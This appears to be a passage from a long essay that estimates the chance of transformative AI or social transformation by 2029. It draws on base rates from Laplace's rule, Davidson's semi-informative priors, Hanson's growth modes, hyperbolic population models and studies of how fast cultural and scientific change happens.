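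Few of the 452 stars had recently held positions that would have let them block their rivals' grants or papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three had sat on the panels that review federal grants, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading scientist. In the subfields of the more heavily cited stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death. In the rest they rose by about 4%, which could be chance.

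This is good evidence that famous scientists slow their fields down, but it doesn't show that Planck was right. An 8.6% increase is much too small to suggest that these subfields had been stuck until someone died. The new papers took up the subfield's usual questions with fresher ideas, and mostly didn't overturn what people already believed. Planck was talking about revolutions, and earlier researchers found little evidence that older scientists accept those more slowly. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that once a revolutionary idea has emerged, scientists may lose too much by resisting it. Plate tectonics fits this suggestion better than it fits Planck's view, since most geologists accepted it within a decade, too soon for deaths to explain much of the change.

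Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, where huge teams share expensive equipment. Research on the largest AI models looks more like particle physics in that respect. Senior researchers at an AI company could still hold back an unfamiliar idea by refusing it computer time, and might do the same to an AI's ideas. But a SAR needs approval only from the people who allocate one company's chips, not from a whole profession. An idea that can be tested in a few weeks is also hard to keep ignoring, and a rival company may try it first.

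Outside the AI companies, Planck's problem could last longer. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) might propose a correct new theory of depression, and psychiatrists might take twenty years to use it. That would delay some of the benefits of the TED-AI, but not the TED-AI itself.

### Spearheads, finches and pop songs

Some researchers have tried to measure the speed of cultural change directly. If culture had a natural speed limit, that limit might also apply to AI, whatever caused it.

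Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change from archaeological artefacts, such as the length of spearheads, the thickness of pots and the diameter of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates for the bodies of animals. Both used the *darwin*, a biologists' unit that measures proportional change per million years:

rate = |ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / Δ*t*

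where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. Over a single year, artefacts typically changed by about 2.2%, roughly one and a half times as fast as animals did. Over a thousand years the gap was much wider, with artefacts changing by about 42% and animals by about 6%.

Perreault also found that change looks faster when researchers measure it over a shorter time. Suppose potters make the walls of their pots 10% thicker in one decade and then return to the old thickness in the next. A researcher who compares only the start and end of those 20 years would see no change, even though thickness changed rapidly in each decade. Archaeologists can usually date recent periods more precisely, so cultural change can seem to be speeding up even when it isn't.

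Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes a 2020 study, led by Ben Lambert of Imperial College London, that compared how fast modern culture and animal populations change. The team analysed 17,094 American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from a medical journal. For each they tracked dozens of traits, such as loud guitars in the songs and engine power in the cars. Modern culture generally changed no faster than Darwin's finches, two moth species and a snail species.

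Lambert's team wrote that "some constraining force" keeps much of modern culture from changing in the long run, according to Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn’t evolving that quickly*. Lambert's colleague Armand Leroi put this down to people's love of the familiar. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion, starts to sound fresh again, and comes back.

The results of Perreault and Lambert seem to conflict. Lambert's team, which had deliberately chosen animals known to evolve quickly, suggested that the difference might come from the two studies' methods and the animals each used. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts show that cultural processes are accelerating* (2019) also looked at popular music, but used a different measure and found that its dynamics had sped up. Both findings could be true if hits come and go faster while the music itself stays much the same.

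These studies track the traits of things that already exist, not anything like the spread of Christianity or of experimental science. A society can be transformed without those traits changing much. The distance between a car's wheels, for example, might barely change during the decades when cars allow people to move from a city centre to the suburbs. Perreault says it is unclear whether his findings extend to social norms, institutions or political structures. The average rate can also hide sudden changes. *Game-Changing Innovations*, a paper on models of cultural change, describes an archaeological record in which long periods of little change separate brief ["cultural explosions"](*Game-Changing Innovations*).

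So no known limit on the speed of cultural change could rule out a transformation by 2029. People's preference for the familiar might keep them loyal to human musicians and doctors, but it would have little effect on which training method an AI company uses.

### Hidden preferences and sudden cascades

The communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure at the start of 1989, and most of them had fallen by the end of it. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) offered an explanation for such sudden revolutions. People who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he called *preference falsification*. This makes the opposition look weaker than it is. A small event that makes it look slightly stronger can then lead people to join it openly, which makes it look stronger still.

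The mathematics comes from threshold models, which *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) illustrates with riots. Joining a riot gets less risky as the crowd grows. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before they do.

Imagine ten people who all privately hate their government, with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The person with a threshold of 0 goes out to protest alone. Nobody else is willing to join a crowd of one, so the protest ends there. Now suppose that the police insult one of the two people with a threshold of 2, and that person's threshold falls to 1:

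0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The insulted person joins the lone protester. That makes a crowd of two, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are in the street. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. An honest opinion poll would have found all ten people against the government in both cases, so no one could have used it to predict which protest would grow. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) compares this to two identical sparks, one of which sputters while the other starts a prairie fire.

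Kuran applied the idea to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*. He argued that East Europeans, by hiding their dislike of their governments, misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, he gives the example of Lenin, who told an audience a few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917 that he would not live to see the great revolution.

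Cascades can also fail. *Positive feedback in collective mobilization* examines the American strike wave of 1886, which grew rapidly and won some early concessions. Employers then fought back, and by the end of the year the Knights of Labor, the union at its centre, was divided and discredited.

A cascade towards AI would need many people who already want it but keep quiet. There may be some. If many teachers secretly use AI to mark essays and each thinks the others would disapprove, one frank conversation in the staff room could change the norm within weeks. But people could equally be hiding their hostility to AI, in which case the cascade would go the other way. Because these preferences are hidden, a forecaster can't count on a cascade in either direction.

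Even a successful cascade changes some things much faster than others. Poland's communist government fell in 1989, but the country needed another 15 years of reform before it joined the European Union.

### Force, threats and small groups

Governments can speed up change by making people comply before they agree. Meiji Japan made schooling compulsory before parents wanted it. Force works best on things that officials can check, such as whether a child is in class, and the changes it brings can be undone just as quickly. England left the Catholic Church in 1534, went back under Mary I, and left again under Elizabeth I, within 25 years. A government could order its own offices to use AI, or order companies to stop training it.

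An outside threat makes delay look more dangerous than change. The American fleet had this effect on Japan's reformers, though Japan still needed decades to change. Competition has the same effect on AI companies, each of which fears that a rival will beat it, and governments that fear each other's weapons may feel the same pressure. This probably brings a SAR closer, but it speeds up social transformation less, because most of daily life isn't part of the competition. Fear of a foreign army might get a country to build power stations faster, but it is hard to see why it would make patients trust an AI surgeon.

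The Pacific conversions suggest that small groups change faster partly because fewer people have to agree. A single school or hospital could reorganise around AI by 2029, and some probably will. Social transformation requires most of them to do so, including many that change slowly.

### What still needs people to agree

A company can build a SAR without persuading the public, so the centuries Christianity took to spread are almost no evidence against a SAR by 2029.

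To settle who pays when an AI doctor makes a mistake, a legislature has to pass rules or judges have to work them out in real cases. For a case to reach a judge, an injured patient has to sue, and the losing side may then appeal. One such case could easily take the three years that remain.

Schooling is even slower. A child who starts school at five in September 2026 will be only eight at the end of 2029. Trust often depends on a track record, which takes time to build. Doctors who want to know whether an AI's cancer treatments keep patients alive for five years have to wait five years. A more intelligent AI might find an earlier sign of success, but someone would still have to show that the sign was reliable.

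A TED-AI might save a lot of time on all of this by drafting laws, tutoring children and patiently arguing its own case to doubters one at a time. But drafting rarely holds up a controversial law. Legislators disagree about what the law should do, and some of them are right to want a long debate. And if Kiley and Vaisey are right about how adults behave, many of the people an AI persuaded would return to their old views.

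The public can also limit AI research. Companies need land, electricity and permission to build, and voters can elect officials who refuse all three. When research moves ahead without public agreement, it is because the public hasn't seriously tried to stop it.

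## Turning history into a starting probability

The durations of past shifts make social transformation by 2029 look unlikely, but we can't use them to estimate how unlikely, because they cover only shifts that succeeded. A base rate also requires a count of the years in which a breakthrough could have come and didn't.

### Seventy years without success

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed how to use such a count by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Three sunrises in three days would hardly justify certainty about the fourth. Laplace assumed that every day had the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day, all chances from 0 to 1 were equally likely.

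The same method works for a run of failures. Let *p* be the unknown chance that AI researchers build a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in any given year. The chance that they fail *T* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*T*. Averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 1, this comes to

∫ (1 − *p*)^*T* d*p* = 1/(*T* + 1)

By the same sum, the chance of *T* + *n* failures in a row is 1/(*T* + *n* + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance of *n* more failures after *T* failures, which is (*T* + 1)/(*T* + *n* + 1). The chance of success within the next *n* years is whatever remains:

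1 − (*T* + 1)/(*T* + *n* + 1) = *n*/(*T* + *n* + 1)

From 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, through 2025, 70 calendar years passed without a TED-AI. The chance of one arriving in the four years from 2026 to 2029 is then 4/75, or about 5%. Since 2026 is nearly over, a stricter forecaster could count it as a 71st year without one, which leaves three years and a 4% chance.

### Why Laplace's rule starts too high

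Before any research has happened, *T* is 0, and the formula gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Nobody who knew how research usually goes should have given the founders of AI even odds of finishing in 1956. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that this early optimism still inflates the forecast today. Forecasters know before the first failure that ambitious projects tend to take a long time, but Laplace's rule lowers the chance of success only as failures accumulate.

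Davidson gives the example of someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses it will stand for another month. Laplace's rule gives roughly this estimate, which is silly because most buildings last for decades.

The post *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* blames the assumption that all probabilities of success are equally likely. Under this assumption, a probability between 0.3456 and 0.3457 is exactly as plausible as one between 0 and 0.0001. But many things rarely succeed, and hardly anything has a success rate of almost exactly 34.565%.

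Another oddity is that the rule's answer depends on how long each trial lasts. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first ten years falls from 91% to 83%. If each lasts a month, it rises to 99%. After 70 years of failure, though, the length of a trial makes almost no difference. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) offers a correction. After *T* years with no successes, the chance of one in the next *n* years is *n*/(*T* + *n*), which is 4/74 here, or 5.4%.

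### Davidson's first-trial probability

Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a lower figure, the *first-trial probability*, which is the chance that the first year of research succeeds. He picks it using common sense and the record of comparable projects, and he calls the result a *semi-informative prior*. He is forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is close to a TED-AI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human.

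If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, the chance of success within the next *n* years becomes

*n*/(*N* + *T* + *n* − 1)

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability is about 1/300, which gives 4/373, or about 1%, for the years 2026 to 2029. A first-trial probability of 1/50 would give 3.3%, and 1/1,000 would give 0.4%.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, calls the method "useless" because the idea of a first trial has no clear meaning. The complaint has some force, since nobody can observe a first-trial probability, but people can debate the date it implies. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, success has even odds of coming within *N* − 1 years. Choosing 1/300 therefore means thinking, in 1956, that AGI was as likely as not to arrive by about 2255.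 Someone who finds that absurdly late would choose a higher probability.

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose his starting probability. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build, and lists eleven successes with a median completion time of 75 years. Because he picked these cases for having succeeded, he adjusts the probability downwards, to between 1/3,000 and 1/50, with 1/300 as a conservative estimate. Another class, famous mathematical conjectures, has better data. Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of the open ones each year, but proving a theorem may not be much like building AGI.

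Another reference class is technologies that researchers are trying to build and that could transform the world. Davidson counts about ten of them in 2020. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests these might include mind reading and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If each of ten such projects had a one-in-twenty chance of success every year, we should expect about five transformations per decade. There have clearly been fewer than that, so Davidson thinks the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. His remaining class, past technologies that transformed work and society, suggests a limit of about 1/130.

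With a lower starting probability, the 70 years of failure also reduce the estimate by less. They cut the chance of success in the next year from 1/2 to 1/72 under Laplace's rule, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 with a first-trial probability of 1/300. If the problem always looked likely to take centuries, 70 years of failure is about what anyone should have expected. It then adds little reason to doubt AI forecasts, though people often dismiss them because researchers have been promising human-level machines since the 1950s.

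How much a forecaster should update on failure also depends on their initial confidence in the first-trial probability, which Davidson measures by the number of *virtual successes*. The figures above set this number to 1. Lowering it to 0.5, the lowest value Davidson favours, reduces the probability for 2026 to 2029 from 1% to about 0.9%.

### Years, researchers or computing power

A calendar year may be the wrong unit for counting trials, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so a year of research now contains more attempts. As an alternative, Davidson counts a trial each time the total research effort so far grows by 1%. He took 4.3% a year as a normal growth rate for a research field and estimated that AI research was growing at about 11%. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half ordinary years.

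This raises the chance of AGI less than proportionally, because the failed years also count two and a half times. The 70 failures become 175, the four coming years become ten, and the chance by the end of 2029 is 10/484, or about 2%, double the calendar-year figure.

Davidson also tried counting a trial for every 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers, since chips get cheaper while companies spend more on them. His published estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, made in 2021, are:

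| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column uses a start date of 2000, roughly when researchers could first afford as much computing power as a human brain might use, so earlier failures hardly count.

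To combine these approaches, Davidson gave each of the three kinds of trial a weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that gave the highest probability of AGI by 2020. His overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

Five of those years have now passed. Davidson had calculated that his 8% should fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2036, that gives about 1.7% for the four years to the end of 2029. His spending assumptions also need updating. His cautious case assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Davidson's higher figures for computing power may therefore be better, although some of the extra trials have already failed to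 produce AGI.

### Counting revolutions instead

Years of research are natural trials for a TED-AI because companies are trying to build one. Nobody is working on social transformation in the same way, so a forecaster can instead count its closest precedents, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two revolutions in about 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, which makes the chance of another in a four-year window 4/6,000, or 0.07%. Counting only the last 300 years leaves one revolution and raises the chance to 4/300, or 1.3%.

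The choice of period changes the answer by a factor of twenty, and neither period is obviously right. The long one gives the year 8000 BC, when a few million people lived by hunting and early farming, the same weight as a year in which billions of people share discoveries over the internet. The short one begins just before the industrial revolution, so it was bound to include one such change, whereas a count beginning in 1850 would include none.

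Davidson avoids some of this by weighting each year by its technological progress, which he measures by the growth of income per person in France. Assuming two transformative events, he gets a chance of at most about 1/130 a year, or 3% over four years.

Davidson uses similar weights to answer the objection that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC, so the record of failure is 7,000 years long. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, counting all those years equally cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.2%. Under his weights, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance is 4–5%.

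| Reference class | Milestone | Chance by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Two economic revolutions in 12,000 years | Social transformation | 0.07% |
| One economic revolution in 300 years | Social transformation | 1.3% |
| Two transformative events, years weighted by progress | Social transformation | up to 3% |
| 70 years of AI research, Laplace's rule | TED-AI | 5.3% |
| 70 years of AI research, first-trial probability 1/300 | TED-AI | 1.1% |
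| The same, counting research effort | TED-AI | 2% |

The choice of reference class matters more than anything else in these calculations. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting the AI clock in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance only from 1.1% to 1.2%. For new evidence to have as large an effect as the choice of class, moving someone from 0.07% to 1.3%, it would have to be about twenty times as likely in a world on the verge of transformation as in one that wasn't.

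The figures for social transformation are also too high in one respect, because they count a revolution as soon as it begins. The industrial revolution took generations to reorganise daily life. Unless the AI revolution is already well under way, it would have to begin and mostly finish within four years.

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has no good reference class of its own. A TED-AI would also be better than top experts at AI research, so a SAR must be at least as likely as a TED-AI by any given date. Davidson's method can't show how much more likely it is. He admits that the judgements behind his first-trial probability are too vague to reflect small changes in the target.

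### Who has to prove what

People who hear that AI will soon transform the world often reply that such a wild claim needs extraordinary evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report, says in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this was his own first reaction. But he came to believe that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

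Karnofsky thinks that people who call a forecast "too wild" are usually relying on a base rate they haven't stated. A founder who says her startup will be the next Google sounds deluded because there are so many startups and nearly all fail. She can argue that hers is different, but her argument has to overcome that low base rate. So he asks which base rate makes transformative AI look wild, and whether it is a good one.

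One way to set a starting probability is to note that most centuries can't be the most important one. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that this century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky objects that this century is unusual, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history and the first programmable computers are less than a century old. Even so, he gets only to about 1 in 1,000, roughly a hundredth of the probability he needs.

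Davidson's reference class gives a probability of 8% by 2036, not far below Karnofsky's figure, and Karnofsky concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous. His argument is reasonable for the coming decades, but it gives little support to a forecast of 2029. He grants that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries, and that this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

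Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, carry a heavier burden of proof. Transformationalists must show that intelligence doesn't require biology, that history works in much the same way over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini argue that none of these claims can be proven scientifically. They see disputes about AI's future as mostly disputes about how technology and history work, which engineers have no special authority to settle.

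The choice between 12,000 years and 300 years is an example. Someone who prefers the longer period sees history as one continuous process, while someone who prefers the shorter one thinks industry changed the process. The count can't show which of them is right. Both kinds of thinking have gone wrong before. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

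In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give some support to Fisher and Severini. They attribute part of the disagreement about AGI to differing definitions, but also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Still, Fisher and Severini ask for more than a forecast of 2029 requires. A SAR could arrive in 2028 even if technological progress stalled in 2035, so the forecast doesn't depend on exponential growth continuing for ever. Anyone who uses a base rate to argue against the singularity also assumes that history will keep working as it has, so sceptics share some of the burden of proof.

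How strong the evidence must be depends on the starting probability. To go from a 1% chance of a TED-AI by 2029 to an even chance, a forecaster needs evidence about 90 times as likely if the TED-AI is coming as if it isn't. A forecaster who starts from Laplace's 5% needs evidence only 18 times as likely. Both requirements are demanding, but a few strong, independent pieces of evidence could together meet either one.

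Some sceptics want expert consensus before they take these forecasts seriously. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, replies that no established field studies the question, that waiting decades for one could be disastrous, and that no new idea would ever gain acceptance if everyone waited for everyone else. This is a good argument for preparing, just as a government can sensibly plan for a flood that has a 2% chance of happening, but it has no bearing on how likely the singularity is.

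### When conditions have changed

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received a short letter every year. The letter gives the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used and whether anyone has built AGI, but doesn't describe particular systems such as ChatGPT. He asks what this person should believe about when AGI will arrive. The exercise keeps the starting probability separate from excitement about the latest model, but the estimate still needs adjusting for evidence about current systems. In 2021, Davidson thought his figures for the next few years were too high because the best systems were so far from AGI. Evidence about how close systems are now could push the estimate up.

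His formula also gives every trial the same underlying chance of success, which can't be right if AGI requires several breakthroughs in a fixed order. In that case success was nearly impossible in 1957 and became more likely as researchers completed the early steps. Davidson tested a version with ten steps and the same chance of success in the first hundred years as the simple model. Its yearly chance started far lower but overtook the simple model's after about 50 years, and from then on the two stayed within a factor of about two. They are close because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps remain. Someone who knew that only one step was left, or that eight steps were left, should give a very different estimate.

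Laplace's sunrise calculation shows the same limit. He counted about 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,251 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. As Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out, we now understand how the sun works, so we no longer have to treat every possible rate of sunrises as equally plausible. An astronomer who found that the sun was about to burn out should not be reassured by the count.

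AI may be a case like this, because humans did the research in all 70 failed years, with at most modest help from AI until recently. If AI systems now do a growing share of the research, 2028 is a different kind of trial from 1978, and the chance of success may be rising each year. A forecaster can't tell from a base rate whether that has happened, and has to find out how much of the research AI is doing and whether research is going faster as a result.

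## Whether history itself is speeding up

A base rate of two economic revolutions in 12,000 years gives every year the same chance of starting another, but revolutions may be coming faster each time. The world economy took hundreds of thousands of years to double when people lived by hunting and gathering, about 900 years when most of them farmed, and less than 20 years most recently. If this acceleration continues, the base rates for social transformation by 2029, which ranged from 0.07% to 3%, are too low.

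### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson divides the past two million years into *growth modes*, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. There are no economic records from the Stone Age, so most of his figures come from population estimates. Until the last few centuries nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people produced about twice as much. He found that three modes fit his 54 data points well.

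| Growth mode | Begins to dominate | Doubling time | Doublings it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

In Hanson's model, a new mode grows alongside the old one. Industry took over so gradually that its contribution would overtake the rest only in 2020, more than two centuries after the industrial revolution began. The economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and by his model the doubling time should have kept falling towards 6.3 years.

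So far, history hasn't sped up. At the crossover from the old growth rate to the new one, growth should be the average of the two, which implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years in 2020. But David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, finds that the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

Hanson guesses the pace of the next growth mode by assuming that the next jump in speed will be about as large as the earlier ones. Farming doubled the economy about 246 times as fast as hunting did, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by these ratios gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow about six-million-fold in a year.

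He estimates the date by counting doublings instead of years. If industry had added only as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075, and comparisons with the much slower evolution of animal brains give 2072 or 2120.

The dates were never very stable. Hanson (1998) said in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message posted online that June, that a new mode might come within about 50 years. His *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which appeared the same month, put the change about a century and a half away. He also found that, with data only up to 1900, his preferred model would have given almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but a crossover in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the model's estimates of speed are more reliable than its estimates of timing.

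His model also indicates how long the transition might take. In his example, a new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% (from 4% to 4.24%, say). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2041. If the same six-year path had started in 2026, it would end in 2032, with most of the growth after the 2029 deadline. In a later blog post, *AI risk again*, he describes the transition as lasting roughly a decade.

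Suppose a forecaster is certain that a new mode will begin by 2100 and considers each year from 2026 on equally likely. The chance that it begins between 2026 and 2029 is then 4 in 75, or about 5%, which is four times the 1.3% from counting one revolution in 300 years. But the pattern does not justify that certainty, since Hanson wrote in December 2000 that it only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. Like the earlier base rates, the 5% includes transitions that have only started by 2029.

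### Why Hanson expects a long wait

Hanson expects human-level AI to bring this kind of growth, but not soon. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gives 2150 as his median date for its arrival and says he is pretty sure it won't come in the next thirty years. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought it was at least a century away and perhaps several.

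Part of his reason is personal. In 1983 he was a physics student who read about some impressive AI demonstrations, decided human-level AI must be close, and left for Silicon Valley to work on it. He stayed in AI research for nine years. He now thinks similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging from them how much work is left.

He prefers to look at where income goes. Far more goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. He says it will be time to worry about AI displacing people once AI's share of income is high, and that this share has been rising very slowly.

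He also expects progress to come in many small steps. If human-level AI needed only one lucky breakthrough, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance would be 1 in 200 each year, or about 2% over four years. But if it needs thousands of small improvements, and researchers have made only half of them in 70 years, they are very unlikely to make the other half by 2029. On this view, even a low estimate that assumes the same chance every year is too high for the next few years.

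Hanson can expect both a long wait and very fast growth afterwards without contradiction, because he uses his growth modes to estimate how fast the economy could grow once a new mode starts, and bases his date for AI on the state of AI research. His date of 2150 is later than every date his preferred growth model gave, which is a little awkward, but he had already found that model less reliable on timing than on speed.

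His evidence about timing is dated, though, because he gave the 2150 estimate when GPT-3 and DALL-E were the AI demonstrations in the news. AI's share of pay may also give little warning of a superhuman AI researcher, since a company could build one and use it internally before earning much from customers. In February 2026 he still wrote, in *AI is Acceleration*, that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about AI's effects on society. We must have learned something from recent systems about how hard AI is to build, even if he is right about its effects.

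### More people, more ideas

Growth may also have sped up continuously, in which case the farming and industrial revolutions are just bumps on one long curve. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, thinks that the rapid growth of the last two centuries could have come about either way. The continuous version has a simple equation. If *y* is the size of the population or the economy, then

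(1/*y*) d*y*/d*t* = *s* *y*^*B*

The left side is the growth rate, and *s* is a constant. When *B* is 0, the growth rate never changes, and growth is exponential. When *B* is 1, something twice as large grows twice as fast, and the solution is

*y* = 1/(*s*(*T* − *t*))

This is *hyperbolic growth*, whose doubling time keeps shrinking so that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, *T*. It has the same shape as 1/(1 − *t*), which Walsh used to explain a true singularity. The quantity doubles each time the time left before *T* halves. A century before *T*, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after takes 25, then 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century.

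The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why human population might grow like this. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful in a given year, and that everyone else can copy it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions. A better plough, for example, lets the same land feed more people, and when most families live near subsistence, the population grows until it has used up the extra food. The larger population then invents things faster still. Roodman reports that Kremer applied this idea to population estimates going back a million years.

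Output can grow even faster than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) uses estimates that the average person in AD 1 produced $444 a year, only $44 above subsistence. As that surplus grew along with the population, world output rose roughly with the square of population, at least until 1973.

Roodman uses a small example to show why technology matters so much here. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double its labour, equipment and skills, which doubles output. If it also doubles its technology, output doubles again, to 4. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so each input, including technology, rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling labour, equipment and skills triples output, and tripling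 technology triples it again, so output rises ninefold, to 36. By the same arithmetic, it would rise 49-fold in the generation after that. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have doubled every generation.

### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known test of hyperbolic growth comes from the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the observation that fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills up. People can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

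*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. It reaches infinity 0.87 of the way through 2026, on Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek", and the exact day was certainly a joke, because the fit's margin of error was five and a half years either way. But the three also meant to provoke a debate about birth control. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" before they could starve, the fate pessimists feared.

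For 1960, when 66.87 years remained, the formula divides 1.79 × 10^11 by 66.87^0.99, or about 64.1, which gives 2.8 billion people. For 2020, when 6.87 years remained, it gives about 27 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway from the paper to doomsday. The prediction would have looked good to anyone who checked only the population that year, but the growth rate was already far off. The formula called for growth of 3% a year in 1994, and the actual rate was about 1.5%. Growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had been slowing ever since.

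Demographers call the cause the *demographic transition*. Before about 1800, women in most societies had many children, but many of those children died young, so population grew slowly. Better food, clean water and medicine then cut the death rate. For a few decades families kept having as many children as before, and population grew rapidly. Then birth rates fell too, because parents no longer needed six children for three to survive, schooling made each child more expensive, women had more opportunities outside the home, and contraception became easier to get.

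This broke Kremer's loop because richer families no longer had more children, though more people still had more ideas and those ideas still made societies richer. No one could have predicted the change from the previous two thousand years of population data, because in nearly all of those years populations had grown when there was more food.

### Roodman's median of 2047

Using world output avoids part of this problem, because people who have fewer children can still get richer. Roodman therefore applied the idea of accelerating growth to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death, and these greatly affect when growth explodes. In some of his simulated histories, all starting in 10,000 BC, it explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000.

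When Roodman started the simulations from the real economy of 2019, output became infinite in a median year of 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. His colleague Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of the economy growing at least 30% a year by 2043. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, an earlier analysis by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years.

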